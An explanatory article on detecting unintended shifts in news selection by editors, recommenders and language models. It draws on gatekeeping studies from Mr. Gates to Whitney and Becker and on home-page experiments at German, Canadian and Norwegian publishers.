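# Detecting value drift when editorial judgment is delegated to recommender and generative models

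## Gatekeeping, news values and what counts as drift

Gatekeeping is the selecting, ordering and shaping of information before it reaches the public. News organizations have always done it because more happens each day than they can publish. Editors long did this work, but software now does a good part of it. A recommender ranks items for each user, usually by predicted behaviour such as clicks. A language model is an AI system that produces text, and a newsroom can instruct it to score, rank, summarize or write stories. In *Rationalisation of the news*, Simon (2025) drew on 143 interviews, the last in January 2024, with news workers at 34 publishers in the United States, Britain and Germany, and found AI in use at every stage from gathering news to distributing it.

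A curator is any person or software system that selects or ranks stories for an audience. Value drift is a change in what a curator favours that nobody responsible for the curator decided to make. It is hard to see from outside because readers see only the stories the curator selected, and those can change for other reasons too.

### Channels and gates

The gatekeeping metaphor comes from a study of food. In May and June 1942, researchers from the State University of Iowa interviewed housewives in a midwestern town of about 60,000 people to learn why families ate what they did. Kurt Lewin's *Field Theory in Social Science* (1951) argues that, since someone in the family eats most of what reaches the table, the main question is how food gets there. It arrives through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning. Lewin, a social psychologist, used the term "gatekeeper" for the person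 who decides whether food enters a channel and whether it moves from one step to the next.

The forces on either side of a gate can differ. A high price discourages a housewife from buying a cut of meat, but once she has bought it, the same price makes her careful not to let it go to waste. Lewin thought the same was true of a news item travelling through a group.

Two further points in Lewin's account apply to software. First, either "impartial rules" or gatekeepers may govern a gate. A recommender looks like a rule, but somebody chose what it should maximize, and many recommenders adjust themselves as new clicks come in, so it fits neither description well. Second, Lewin distinguished a change in which foods are available from a change in the weight people give to cost, health, taste or status. Wartime shortages led Americans to eat more glandular meat, while the campaign for nutritious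 eating tried to make people give more weight to health. A list of dinners would not show which kind of change had affected what people ate.

David Manning White brought the idea into journalism by having one wire editor write down why he rejected stories.

### News values

News values are the criteria by which a curator treats one story as more newsworthy than another. Journalists often find theirs hard to state. The best-known attempt to do it for them is by two peace researchers in Oslo, Galtung and Ruge (1965), in *The Structure of Foreign News*, who compared the world to a mass of radio stations all transmitting at once and asked which signals a listener would stop at. They proposed twelve factors. An event is likelier to become news if:

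- it unfolds within the publication's cycle, as a murder does for a daily paper and economic development does not
- it is large
- its meaning is clear
- it is culturally close or otherwise relevant to the audience
- it fits what people expect or want
- it is, within those limits, surprising or rare
- it is in the news already
- it balances the other stories on the page
- it concerns elite nations
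- it concerns elite people
- a writer can tell it as the doing of particular individuals
- its consequences are bad

Galtung and Ruge hypothesized that the first eight of their twelve news factors would hold in any culture and the last four at least in the "north-western corner of the world". They wrote that the proper test would be to watch journalists at work, but they had no such data.

Composition, the news factor concerned with balance, makes an editor's preferences hard to measure. An editor with a bulletin full of foreign stories will run a weak domestic one for balance, but would reject the same story on another day without any change in values.

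Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, revised the list after examining a week of ten British newspapers from November 2014 and the year's most shared stories on social media. Their fifteen values are exclusivity, bad news, conflict, surprise, audio-visuals, shareability, entertainment, drama, follow-up, the power elite, relevance, magnitude, celebrity, good news and the news organization's own agenda. Shareability, the likelihood that people will pass a story on, has no counterpart in Galtung and Ruge's 1965 list. Galtung and Ruge reasoned about foreign news from the psychology of perception, while Harcup and O'Neill coded published British stories of all kinds, so the difference between the lists doesn't measure how much editors' values had changed. It does seem clear that pressure on news values can come from outside the newsroom. Harcup (2023), in *The Struggle for News Value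 in the Digital Era*, describes publishers hurrying to adapt whenever a platform adjusts its algorithm, for fear that potential readers online will see less of their work.

### Where influences come from

Scholars usually sort the influences on news into five levels. *Gatekeeping Theory* (Shoemaker and Vos, 2009) names them as the individual, communication routines, the organization, the social institution and the social system. In an earlier scheme, from *Mediating the Message* (Shoemaker and Reese, 1996), the top two levels were ideology and influences from outside the organization. The individual level covers a journalist's background and beliefs. Routines are habits of work, such as relying on official sources. Ownership and commercial goals belong to the organization, advertisers and governments to the social institution, and a society's broad assumptions to the social system. The course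 text *Hierarchy of Influences Model* points out that the scheme makes no causal predictions.

*The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) recounts an individual-level example from White's time on a copy desk in Peoria, Illinois, in the summer of 1947. The managing editor remarked that the columns of Westbrook Pegler, a fierce conservative, had been getting noticeably shorter. White had been cutting sentences and whole paragraphs without being asked, perhaps without being aware of it, and came to think that his own liberal politics were the reason. Column length, though a crude measure, was enough to reveal the cuts.

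A machine curator operates at several levels of gatekeeping at once. Ranking by clicks becomes a routine, the organization chooses the target, and an outside supplier may own the ranking model. Simon expects some control to pass from journalists to AI systems and, along with it, some power to pass to technology companies.

### Policy that nobody states

In *Social Control in the Newsroom* (1955), Warren Breed, a reporter who became a sociologist, studied how a publisher's preferences shape coverage when nobody may openly order a slant. He interviewed a non-random sample of about 120 newsmen, mostly in the northeastern United States, at papers selling between 10,000 and 100,000 copies a day. Of the 72 staff members whose views he could compare with their paper's policy, 42 were more liberal and only 3 more conservative, yet the papers mostly followed their policies.

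New reporters never heard the policy stated. They said they learned it "by osmosis", which Breed found meant reading the paper every day, modelling stories on what was there, and no longer writing phrases that editors kept striking out. When one reporter was following the build-up to a strike, the boss "said something about it"; the reporter took the hint and the paper ran less. Papers slanted the news this way through what they left out, what they chose and where they placed it, and rarely through false statements. Reese and Ballinger quote Breed's own memory of working on a Hearst paper in Oakland, where an older colleague advised opening a report on a patriotic day with bands playing and flags flying. A year later Breed gave a younger reporter the same tip.

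Breed's study describes how a newspaper's policy lasts. Editors shielded the publisher from arguments about the policy, and Breed thought it stayed unchanged because it went undiscussed, though the study did not follow any paper over time. The ways staff learn policy could presumably also spread a change, since newcomers who learn from the printed paper pick up its current policy, even if that policy has recently shifted. The absence of a memo is therefore weak evidence that a shift was unintended, because someone may have wanted it and conveyed that through hints.

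### How software chooses

A news recommender starts with a pool of eligible stories, such as everything from the past two days. A statistical model estimates how likely each reader is to open, finish or share each story, based on what that reader and similar readers did before. The system combines these estimates into a score, often a weighted sum, and sorts the stories by it. Fixed rules then adjust the order, for instance by limiting the number of stories on one subject or keeping the top slot for the editors' choice. The system logs what readers do, and those logs become training data for the next round.

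Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of two stories for the same reader. A reader might have an 8 percent chance of opening a crime report and a 2 percent chance of finishing it, compared with 4 and 3.5 percent for a report on the city council. If the score simply adds the two figures, the crime report ranks first, by 10 to 7.5. If an engineer makes finishing count four times as much, the council report ranks first, by 18 to 16.

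A publisher may want well-informed readers, but its logs don't measure how well informed they are. The recommender therefore optimizes a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the publisher values. Each proxy favors different news values. Harcup and O'Neill found that, among 25 of the most shared British news stories of 2014, 17 had entertainment value and 3 were about the power elite. The sample is small, and people also share stories they disapprove of, but a system built to maximize shares would learn from this kind of data.

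A language model gets its preferences differently. Its developer trains it to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and produce answers that human raters or automated graders score highly. A newsroom can then give it a batch of stories with a written instruction, such as to rate each from 0 to 10 for its importance to residents of one city, and use an ordinary program to sort the stories by rating. This doesn't require click data. Values enter through the training text, which reflects its writers' sense of what is important, through the later training, and through the instruction. If the instruction is only to pick "the most important stories", the model's training determines what "important" means.

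Suppliers can change either kind of system after a newsroom has tested it. With language models, this can happen in two ways. In version drift, the provider changes how it serves a model, but the name still refers to the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model that the name refers to. A language model's answers also vary at random. It can give the same story a 6 and then a 7 within a minute, so a tester has to repeat the question many times before and after a change to distinguish drift from randomness.

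### Telling drift from its rivals

Value drift is a change over time in what a curator favours among comparable material, when those responsible for the curator did not decide on that change. Those responsible are the people with editorial responsibility, the duty to answer for what is selected and published. A machine favours a story by placing it higher. Drift can result from a deliberate decision about something other than what to favour. For example, an engineer might raise a weight to keep readers on the site longer and fill the page with crime stories, without anyone having decided to favour crime.

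Suppose a recommender fills a news site's home page with 200 stories a month, and the number about crime rises from 20 in March to 40 in September.

The simplest explanation is a supply shift, a change in the mix of stories on offer. A first check for this is the selection ratio, which is a category's share of what the site published divided by its share of what the curator had to choose from. Suppose the pool held 2,000 stories in each month, and 200 of the March stories were about crime. Crime then made up 10 percent of both the pool and the page in March, a ratio of 1. In September it made up 20 percent of the page. If the September pool held 400 crime stories, the ratio is still 1, and the change on the page matches the change in supply. If the pool held 200 again, the ratio has risen to 2 and supply, at least by this count, does not explain the change.

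The ratio has two weaknesses. September's crimes may have been graver than March's, which a count by category would not show. And a curator that balances its page, as Galtung and Ruge supposed editors do, might have let crime rise only to 15 percent when the supply doubled, lowering the ratio to 0.75 with no change in values. A fixed test deck avoids both problems. The tester gives the curator the same set of stories in March and September, so differences in its choices cannot come from supply.

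If the deck also shows crime moving up, the readers may have changed. After a notorious local trial, people might open more crime stories, and a recommender with the same objective and weights would rank crime higher because its predictions had gone up. To test this, the site has to hold the readers constant as well, by running the September system on March's reading histories and click data. The result may still be unclear, because readers can only click on what they see, and a recommender that shows more crime collects more clicks on crime. Lewin's interviews had already suggested that "people like what they eat rather than eat what they like". When this feedback loop is present, the site can't tell from its logs alone how much of the new appetite for crime stories the recommender produced. It would need to give some readers a page without the recommender and compare the two groups.

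Alternatively, the editor may have changed the policy deliberately, perhaps by having the weights altered to increase crime coverage. Dated records of settings, instructions and model versions would help to establish this. So would asking the staff directly, since little of the policy in the newsrooms Breed studied was written down.

The editors' own standards may also have changed. In many systems editors rate stories for importance, pin some to the top or decide which ones are labelled "crime". If they have come to rate crime more highly, a recommender that uses their ratings will rank crime stories higher even if the recommender itself has not changed. If they have begun to file court reports under crime, part of the doubling comes only from relabelling. Asking them to rate and label March's stories again, without seeing their earlier answers, would reveal either change. When the curator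 is a human editor, a change of standards that nobody decided on counts as drift rather than as an alternative explanation for it.

Each of these explanations could account for a home page with 40 crime stories instead of 20, and more than one can be true at once. Drift is the likely explanation only if the change persists when the candidate stories and reader data are held constant, the editors' standards have not changed, and nobody responsible chose it. An unannounced update by a supplier could cause this.

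Detecting drift requires comparing the same curator's choices on at least two dates. If a recommender picks twice as much crime on one day as the site's editors would from the same pool, that doesn't show drift, because the gap may have been the same since the recommender's first day. White's trimmed columns are ambiguous for the same reason. White may have cut more as the summer went on, or may simply have cut more than a predecessor did.

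The word "drift" does not imply that things have got worse. Breed met a reporter on a conventional daily just north of the Mason-Dixon line who kept writing about Black Americans and race relations, subjects on which the paper had had no policy. The reporter had no assignment to cover them and worked overtime to document the stories. The reporter's boss disagreed with the idea but printed the stories anyway.

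## One wire editor studied in 1949 and 1966, and 46 editors tested in 1979

In February 1949, less than two years after trimming Pegler's columns, David Manning White arranged to see everything that another editor threw away. White called him "Mr. Gates". He was in his mid-forties, had about 25 years' experience in journalism, and chose the national and international news for a morning paper that sold about 30,000 copies in an industrial Midwestern city. Reese and Ballinger identify the paper as the Peoria *Star* and say that Mr. Gates also taught journalism for White at Bradley University, so he knew White, who would be reading his notes.

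### A week of rejected copy

*The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964, a reprint of a 1950 article) describes how Mr. Gates recorded his reasons for rejecting dispatches. Three news agencies, the Associated Press, United Press and International News Service, sent dispatches to the desk throughout the evening. From February 6 to 13, Mr. Gates put every dispatch he did not use into a large box. At one in the morning, after finishing his pages, he went through the box and wrote on each dispatch why he had rejected it, or left it blank if he could not recall a reason. This took him up to two hours a night.

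White then measured the wire copy the paper received and the copy it printed, counting five lines of wire copy as one column inch. His text gives the amount received as approximately 12,400 inches, but the categories in his table add up to 11,910. The calculations below use the table because only the table divides the total by subject. Mr. Gates printed 1,297 inches, or 10.9 percent of the table's total.

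Mr. Gates gave 1,333 reasons for rejecting stories. In 423 cases he thought the story not worth reporting. White classed the other 910 as choices among reports of the same event, though that heading fits few of them. Among these, Mr. Gates cited lack of space 640 times, a wish to wait for later news 172 times, and a preference for another agency's version only 20 times. He complained about space more often as the evening went on, and a story with a good chance of reaching the front page at eight o'clock might not be worth the remaining space at eleven.

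White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective". Mr. Gates rejected one story because "He's too Red" and marked others "B.S." or "Propaganda". He wrote "Never use this" on copy about the Townsend Plan, an old-age pension scheme he thought little of. Such blunt refusals were rare. Propaganda, matters of taste and things he would never use account for 55 of the 1,333 reasons. He rejected many more stories as dull, vague or uninteresting. These are value judgments too, but other editors might well have made the same ones. Because White studied only one editor, he couldn't tell which judgments were personal and which were common in the trade.

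The week happened to include a small test of consistency, because all three agencies carried the same complaint from Cardinal Samuel Stritch. He had objected that the agencies did not name their sources in reports on the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. Mr. Gates rejected all three versions within an evening, but his explanation changed. He wrote "Would pass, propaganda itself" on the first, "No space—pure propaganda" on the second, and just "Would pass" on the third.

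The editor's general account of himself is no better a guide to his choices. Asked later about his prejudices, he listed Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, and added that he did not much help "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome". Yet on February 9 he gave the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty about 22 column inches, more than half as much as all the political news on his pages. He also said that a story's category "definitely enters into my choice", but White saw no conscious choice by category in the same week.

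### From column inches to preferences

The selection ratio compares what Mr. Gates printed with the copy he received. It is 1 when a category makes up the same share of both.

| Category | Received (%) | Used (%) | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human interest | 35.0 | 23.2 | 0.66 |
| International politics | 15.1 | 13.6 | 0.90 |
| National politics | 14.5 | 15.8 | 1.09 |
| Labour | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1.00 |
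| State politics | 4.7 | 6.8 | 1.43 |
| Crime | 4.4 | 3.2 | 0.71 |
| War | 4.0 | 5.6 | 1.38 |
| Disaster | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.00 |
| International economics | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.34 |
| Education | 3.2 | 4.3 | 1.35 |
| Farm | 2.5 | 6.0 | 2.38 |
| National economics | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.34 |
| Science | 1.7 | 4.9 | 2.82 |

The ratios come from White's column inches. Dividing his rounded percentages instead would give 2.9 for science.

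Mr. Gates said he went for human interest stories "in a big way", and they filled more of the paper than any other category. But their share of the paper was the lowest of any category relative to their share of the supply. The agencies sent so many that they still filled the most space after he discarded 93 percent of them. Farm and science news, which he didn't list among his preferences, had a share of the paper well over twice their share of the supply.

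These figures describe what he did with each category, but they may not each reflect his taste. Farm stories may have served readers in a farming state. Science had only 63 inches in seven issues, so a few long articles could have produced its ratio. The crime figure is also weak evidence of his taste. White inferred that crime did not appeal to Mr. Gates, but then pointed out that no big crime story had broken on the day White was examining.

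A single number for the whole mix is useful when there are many categories to watch. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, expresses how far one set of shares departs from another. If *u* is a category's share of the copy used and *r* its share of the copy received, the divergence of used from received is the sum over all categories of

*u* × ln(*u* / *r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and the result is in units called nats. The fraction *u* / *r* is the selection ratio. Human interest contributes 0.232 × ln(0.66), or −0.095. Farm news adds 0.052 and science 0.050, and the other ten categories together add 0.067. The total is 0.074 nats, or about 0.08 if one starts from the rounded percentages.

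The result would have been zero if the shares had been identical, and 1.05 nats if Mr. Gates had printed only human interest, so 0.074 is a small departure from identical shares. It corresponds to a geometric average selection ratio of about 1.08 across the printed inches.

Even that overstates the evidence for preferences, because random selection alone would produce some divergence. For *n* stories drawn at random from *k* categories, the expected divergence is roughly (*k* − 1) / (2*n*). White did not count the printed stories, but if they averaged eight inches, there were about 160, and the expected divergence would be close to 0.04 nats. About half of Mr. Gates's divergence could therefore be due to chance.

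The divergence also doesn't show which topics an editor favors. It might stay the same if an editor replaced a preference for science stories with an equally strong preference for crime stories. It can flag a change in the mix, but the individual ratios are needed to show where the change occurred.

### The same desk in 1966

In 1966, Paul Snider, another journalism researcher, found Mr. Gates, then 63, at the same paper and repeated the study over five working days chosen at random, October 10 to 14. *På återbesök hos Mr. Gates* (Spetz, 1967), a summary for Sweden's board for psychological defence, gives the full results.

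Much had changed at the paper by 1966. It now took only the Associated Press, so Mr. Gates could no longer pick the best of three versions of a story and sometimes had to rework the one he had. He received 1,971 column inches of copy and used 631, or 32 percent. The city's two competing papers had come under one owner in 1954. The staff had shrunk, advertising had grown, and the front page set aside 35 inches a day for pictures of local men serving in Vietnam.

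Supply had also changed, most obviously because the United States was at war. One way to estimate how much of the new mix the change in supply explains is to calculate what Mr. Gates would have printed in 1966 if he had treated each category as he did in 1949. War news made up 14.9 percent of the 1966 supply, and multiplying that by its 1949 ratio of 1.38 gives 20.5. The results for all 13 categories add up to 109.7, so each has to be scaled down to make the total 100, which brings war news to 18.7 percent.

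| Category | Received 1949 (%) | Received 1966 (%) | Used 1949 (%) | Expected 1966 (%) | Used 1966 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 4.0 | 14.9 | 5.6 | 18.7 | 17.7 |
| Crime | 4.4 | 11.9 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 16.8 |
| Human interest | 35.0 | 14.2 | 23.2 | 8.6 | 13.6 |
| National politics | 14.5 | 18.1 | 15.8 | 18.0 | 9.2 |
| International politics | 15.1 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 10.4 | 5.7 |
| Science | 1.7 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 2.7 |

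Changes in what the wire supplied account for the whole rise in war news and about a third of the rise in crime news. They account for none of the fall in national politics, which took up more of the wire in 1966 than in 1949 but less of the paper.

Readers saw fewer human interest stories in 1966 than in 1949, but the agencies were also sending far fewer. Mr. Gates's selection ratio for them rose from 0.66 to 0.96, so by that measure he had become more willing to print them. Snider took the decline as a sign that newspapers had become more interested in hard news.

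Ranking the 13 categories by selection ratio in each year and correlating the two rankings gives about −0.02, so Mr. Gates's preferences in the 1966 week had almost no relation to those of 1949. That would be a remarkable change in one man, but the remaining differences may have causes other than drift. Snider attributed the crime figure to two trials that newspapers across the continent were covering heavily. White had filed the Mindszenty trial under human interest, so part of the apparent turn from human interest to crime may come from how the two researchers labelled court cases. Disaster news rose partly because a storm in Texas supplied 35 percent of Friday's copy, and an arrangement with the evening paper under the same owner obliged Mr. Gates to use it.

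The larger fraction of copy used also affects the comparison. If an editor prints 32 percent of what comes in, a category's ratio can't exceed 3.1, even if he prints every word of it. In 1949 the maximum was 9.2. An editor who printed everything would have a ratio of 1 in every category, whatever his tastes. Ratios from two periods are therefore easiest to compare when the curator had to be about equally selective in both.

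Mr. Gates gave largely the same answers as in 1949, according to Spetz, and again denied trying to fill a quota for any category. He had become more confident of his neutrality. Okigbo, in *Gatekeeping in the Nigerian Press*, quotes him as saying that he had overcome some personal feelings about politics and religion through equal treatment, and "I feel that I am neutral". Snider also observed that Mr. Gates knew and agreed with his paper's written and unwritten policy. In the terms of Breed's study, he had either absorbed the policy or shared it from the start.

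### Choosing or copying

Later researchers doubted that Mr. Gates had exercised much choice. *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* (Whitney and Becker, 1982) cites a calculation by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who ranked the categories by how much the agencies sent and again by how much Mr. Gates used. The correlation between the two rankings was .64 for 1949 and .80 for 1966, on a scale where 1 means the orders are identical and values near 0 mean they are unrelated. On this reading, he had reproduced the agencies' mix without realizing it.

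Whitney and Becker describe these correlations as covering seven categories, but calculating them from the 13 categories in White's and Snider's tables gives the same two figures. The number of categories matters because a correlation of .64 could quite easily arise by chance across seven categories but would seldom do so across 13.

In *Across the Desk*, Gieber (1956) found similar practices at 16 Wisconsin afternoon papers he visited, all of which relied on the Associated Press alone. They used 51 percent of the items it sent, ranging from 37 to 69 percent, and their mix of categories was a statistically "good sample" of the wire. The editors said they had no time to weigh stories. The printers' demand for copy largely dictated one editor's work, and another took whatever was on the agency's daily list of recommended top stories. Gieber wrote that "the automaton has not yet taken over the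 wire desk", but thought selection had become mechanical. If readers got politics one day and a glut of crime the next, he attributed it to what the agency sent and to editors letting it through.

Because of the ceiling on selection ratios, no category could exceed 1.44 at the paper that used 69 percent of the items, so its editor's tastes had little chance to affect the mix of stories. They could still affect how stories were presented. Six of the 16 editors said they used headlines and placement to emphasize news about Republicans, and Gieber's check of their pages confirmed it. Counting the items each paper used would have missed this. For software that ranks stories on a site where almost everything may be available, position is a better measure than inclusion.

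The word "mirrored" also needs care because a high correlation between the wire's mix of categories and the editor's selection has several possible explanations. The editor could have copied the wire's proportions, picked stories at random without regard to category, or judged each story on merit, if good stories were equally common in every category. Researchers had to change the supply to tell these explanations apart.

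### Two decks of 98 cards

In May 1979, Whitney and Becker tested editors who selected wire news at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio. Of the 52 they identified, 46 agreed to take part, 29 from newspapers and 17 from television. Each editor received two decks of cards with what looked like the opening paragraphs of wire stories, and picked 21 cards from each deck. A deck had 98 cards, about as many stories as the Associated Press sent in one newspaper cycle.

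The stories came from current and old newspaper files, four-year-old wire copy and invented items written in the same style. Whitney and Becker replaced weekday names with "today" or "yesterday" and left out anything of special current interest. They also dropped stories that two judges could not reliably assign to one of seven categories.

One deck was balanced, with 14 stories in each category. The other had roughly the proportions of the wire copy in the studies of Mr. Gates, from 5 labour stories to 24 international ones. Five people with editing experience at Ohio State University rated every story for newsworthiness from 1 to 5. The researchers matched the average ratings within each category across the decks so that neither deck had better stories. A coin toss decided which deck a fieldworker's first editor saw first, and the order alternated for later editors. The order made no detectable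 difference to the results.

Before looking at the outcome, Whitney and Becker set out what each pattern would mean. If editors picked evenly from the balanced deck, they were following the mix they were given. If they still picked the usual wire proportions, they and the agencies shared news values. If they did neither, they might follow the mix only when it looked normal and otherwise fall back on their own judgment.

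| Category | Picked from balanced deck (%) | Ratio | Share of weighted deck (%) | Picked from weighted deck (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 11.0 | 0.77 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.04 |
| Accidents and disasters | 20.7 | 1.45 | 7.1 | 7.3 | 1.03 |
| Crime and vice | 16.0 | 1.12 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 1.29 |
| Human interest | 11.7 | 0.82 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 1.25 |
| National | 22.2 | 1.55 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 1.21 |
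| Political | 9.7 | 0.68 | 21.4 | 21.7 | 1.01 |
| International | 8.7 | 0.61 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 0.55 |

Each category made up 14.3 percent of the balanced deck. In the weighted deck, the number of stories offered in each category correlated at .71 with the number picked. The editors did not pick evenly from the balanced deck, and their picks were not close to the wire's usual proportions either. The shares picked from the two decks were unrelated, with a correlation of −.05. Whitney and Becker concluded that newsrooms accept the agencies' proportions "uncritically", and that agencies and editors do not routinely share news values.

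The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the correlations have only seven data points, even though the 46 editors made 966 picks from each deck. The usual 95 percent interval around .71 runs from about −.09 to .95, and the interval around −.05 runs from about −.77 to .73. A single category can change the result a lot. Without international news, the correlation in the weighted deck would have been .97. Winter, Eyal and Rogers point out in *Issue-Specific Agenda-Setting* that with seven cases, a rank correlation has to reach .714 to pass the conventional one-tailed test. Whitney and Becker reported their rank correlation of .62 for the weighted deck as significant, but it falls short of that threshold.

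Second, raw shares are not a fair comparison between decks, because an editor with completely fixed preferences would still pick more political stories when the deck held more of them. Selection ratios are fairer. They correlate at about .50 across the two decks, mostly because international news came last in both. Applying the balanced deck's ratios to the weighted deck, as with Mr. Gates's two weeks, predicts the editors' picks with a correlation of .73, compared with .71 for supply alone. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the editors took their cue from the mix or kept the same tastes while the supply changed.

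It does establish that the mix of stories on offer can substantially change the output even when the editors stay the same. The same people gave politics 10 percent of their picks from one deck and 22 percent from the other, usually within half an hour. Someone who saw only the two sets of picks might have concluded that the editors had suddenly become more interested in politics.

### Building a deck for a machine

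Some ratios changed between the decks, with accidents falling from 1.45 to 1.03 and human interest rising from 0.82 to 1.25. The editors may have responded to the mix, but the decks also contained different stories, and average ratings from five judges could not make the decks equivalent. A few gripping accident reports in the balanced deck would have had the same effect on the accident ratio.

With software, a tester can vary the supply while keeping a core set of stories fixed. The tester might put the same 70 core stories, ten from each of seven categories, into every deck. Another 70 stories fill out the deck, spread evenly across the categories in one version and mostly about crime in the other. The curator ranks all 140, and the tester looks only at the order of the core stories.

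If that order is the same in both versions, the mix doesn't affect the curator's judgments, and a rise in the supply of crime stories is enough to explain a later rise on the live site. If the core crime stories rank lower when the deck is full of crime, the curator is balancing its selection. If they rank higher, it is treating abundance as a sign of importance, which is close to what Whitney and Becker suspected of their editors. For some systems the answer follows from the design. A language model that rates each story in a separate request has no information about the rest of the deck, but one that picks from a list does.

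Detecting drift requires repeating a test years later with the same material, which none of these studies did. White and Snider studied the same editor at two dates, but with different stories. Gieber gave the Wisconsin editors a mock wire file, and Whitney and Becker used their decks, but neither study repeated the test. A fixed test deck would make the repeat possible, provided the tester also keeps the stories in the same order.

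Mr. Gates ran out of space during the evening, so a story's chances depended on when it arrived. A tester should therefore also run the deck in several shuffled orders, several times each, to learn how much position matters. The three versions of the Stritch story show why a tester should record decisions separately from the reasons given for them.

The age of the stories is harder to deal with. If Snider had brought White's box of dispatches back to Peoria, Mr. Gates would have known how the Mindszenty trial ended. A language model trained on later text may likewise contain the outcome of an old story, and a newer version may contain more of it than the previous one. Removing dates and choosing routine stories, as Whitney and Becker did, reduces the problem but leaves out breaking news, where an editor's judgment matters most.

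The tester can also compare the results story by story, which avoids relying on only seven data points. Each of the 70 core stories has a rank for each date. If a curator starts ranking court reports lower and police reports higher, the total for crime may stay the same even though the ranks of the ten crime stories change.

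## News publishers' own recommenders: editors against algorithms on the home page

Unlike an outside tester, a publisher that runs its own recommender can show some visitors the editors' page and others the software's page on the same day, with the same stories available. One large German news site did this for more than 20 weeks.

### One slot on a German home page

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021) describe the experiment in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, a working draft of an article later published in *Management Science*. The site drew more than 20 million visitors a month, made most of its money from advertising and had no paywall. The test ran from December 2017 to May 2018 and included everyone who opened the home page.

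The page listed about 80 articles in an order chosen by an editor. Each time a reader opened or reloaded it, software randomly assigned that session to the editor's order or to an altered one. The altered order kept the first three articles in place, and a recommender filled the fourth slot. It predicted which category the reader was most likely to open, based on the reader's past clicks and what other readers were clicking at the time, and moved up an article from that category. The chosen article moved up a median of ten places. Because the software assigned sessions rather than people, a regular reader saw both versions on different visits.

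Across all sessions, the fourth slot drew 1.1 percent fewer clicks with the recommender than with the editor. Comparing each reader's sessions only with that reader's other sessions shows a gain of about 4 percent for the recommender. This second comparison excludes people who came only once, and the recommender did badly with people it had no data on. The editor's choice drew more clicks from readers with up to three earlier visits. The recommender moved ahead at about five visits and was 18.5 percent better at 50, after which more history added little.

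The editor also did relatively well when the news was surprising, such as when Germany's coalition talks took unexpected turns. In the published version, Peukert, Sen and Claussen (2024) estimate that the best mix of editor and recommender would raise clicks by up to 13 percent. Experienced editors did better against the software than inexperienced ones, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Algorithmic recommendation technology or human curation?* (2023).

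All this measures the editor's performance by clicks, which are the recommender's objective. Claussen and colleagues think that is fair because the categories editors put on the home page also get the most clicks. But being on the home page brings clicks, so the correlation doesn't show what the editors were aiming for.

The recommender also narrowed what people read from the fourth slot. The draft measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use for market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared percentages of a reader's clicks in each broad category, so a reader who clicks on only one category scores 10,000. The average was about 7,500, and the recommender raised it by 6 percent. A reader who went from 85 percent politics and 15 percent sport to 88 and 12 would show roughly that increase. The increase was larger for frequent visitors and for readers whose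 tastes were narrow before the experiment. This is better evidence that reading narrowed than that anyone's reading changed much, because the slot received only about 3 percent of the site's clicks and anyone who clicked on it just once scored 10,000.

During the experiment, the recommender stopped receiving new personal data on January 1, 2018, because someone had written the year 2017 into the code that loaded readers' click histories. Nobody noticed for six days. In that time the recommender's picks drew 11 percent fewer clicks than the editor's, and the results worsened by the day. The loss was measurable because the editor's page ran at the same time. A fixed test deck might well have missed the fault, because the recommender's data on each reader had stopped changing while the news and the readers kept changing.

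### What editors handed over and what they kept

Sophi, the software system of the Canadian national newspaper The Globe and Mail, began as an analytics tool and by 2020 was running 99 percent of the paper's digital properties. Sonali Verma, a senior product manager there, wrote for the publishers' association WAN-IFRA that Sophi scores each story by what it contributes to subscriptions, registrations and advertising, and updates every page every ten minutes. In a test against traditional curation, Sophi raised click-through from the home page by more than 17 percent and the rate of new subscriptions by more than 10 percent.

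Aftenposten, Norway's largest newspaper, was more cautious. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test there with about 58,000 subscribers from November 30, 2023, to January 2, 2024. Three of the six researchers work for Schibsted, which owns Aftenposten. Software already filled most of the front page, in the same order for everyone. The test added a personal score for half the subscribers.

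| | German site | The Globe and Mail | Aftenposten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides | The fourth slot | Nearly every slot on the home page and section pages | Up to 90 percent of the front page |
| Editors place | All other slots | The top three stories on the home and business pages | The first four articles and three or four others |
| Other rules editors kept | Choice of the 80 or so articles | Maximum number of stories per section, maximum age, unsuitable articles excluded, right to override | Choice of eligible articles, minimum numbers of some types, a news value for each article, right to override |
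| Data recorded | Clicks in each session, readers' click histories | Each story's placements and readers' responses | Articles seen and clicked, scroll depth, reading time |

The Globe's limits on the mix, such as at most four politics stories and two sports stories, keep one section from taking over the page. They don't control which politics stories appear, so the selection could shift from legislation to personalities without breaking a rule. Editors did catch one such shift. *I am an editor what can AI do for me* recounts that articles about Donald Trump drew so many readers that the paper could not publish enough of them. The editors cut back, against the algorithm's recommendations, because the subject was crowding out others. A subject that slowly disappeared from the page would be harder to notice.

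The Globe had a good way to notice both. While it was introducing Sophi, a home page editor received two pictures every ten minutes, one of the page as people had arranged it and one of Sophi's proposal, according to Digiday's *‘Distribution is something computers can do better’*. The comparison built trust, and the newspaper then largely handed the work over to Sophi. Repeating the comparison for a few hours each month would have shown whether the gap between the editors' page and Sophi's was growing.

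Most of the public evidence on Sophi comes from the company that was selling it. Hermida and Simon, in *AI in the Newsroom*, found that news coverage of Sophi relied heavily on the Globe's press releases and on award announcements. Their requests over several years to interview the people involved were turned down. Verma also cited a year in which no reader had complained or asked about a computer, but readers cannot see which stories a page left out.

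The Globe sold Sophi to the analytics company Mather Economics in August 2023. Hermida and Simon still detected it on the Globe's site in April 2024, so by then the newspaper depended on an outside owner for a system it had built. They also detected Sophi on other news sites, most of them local or regional.

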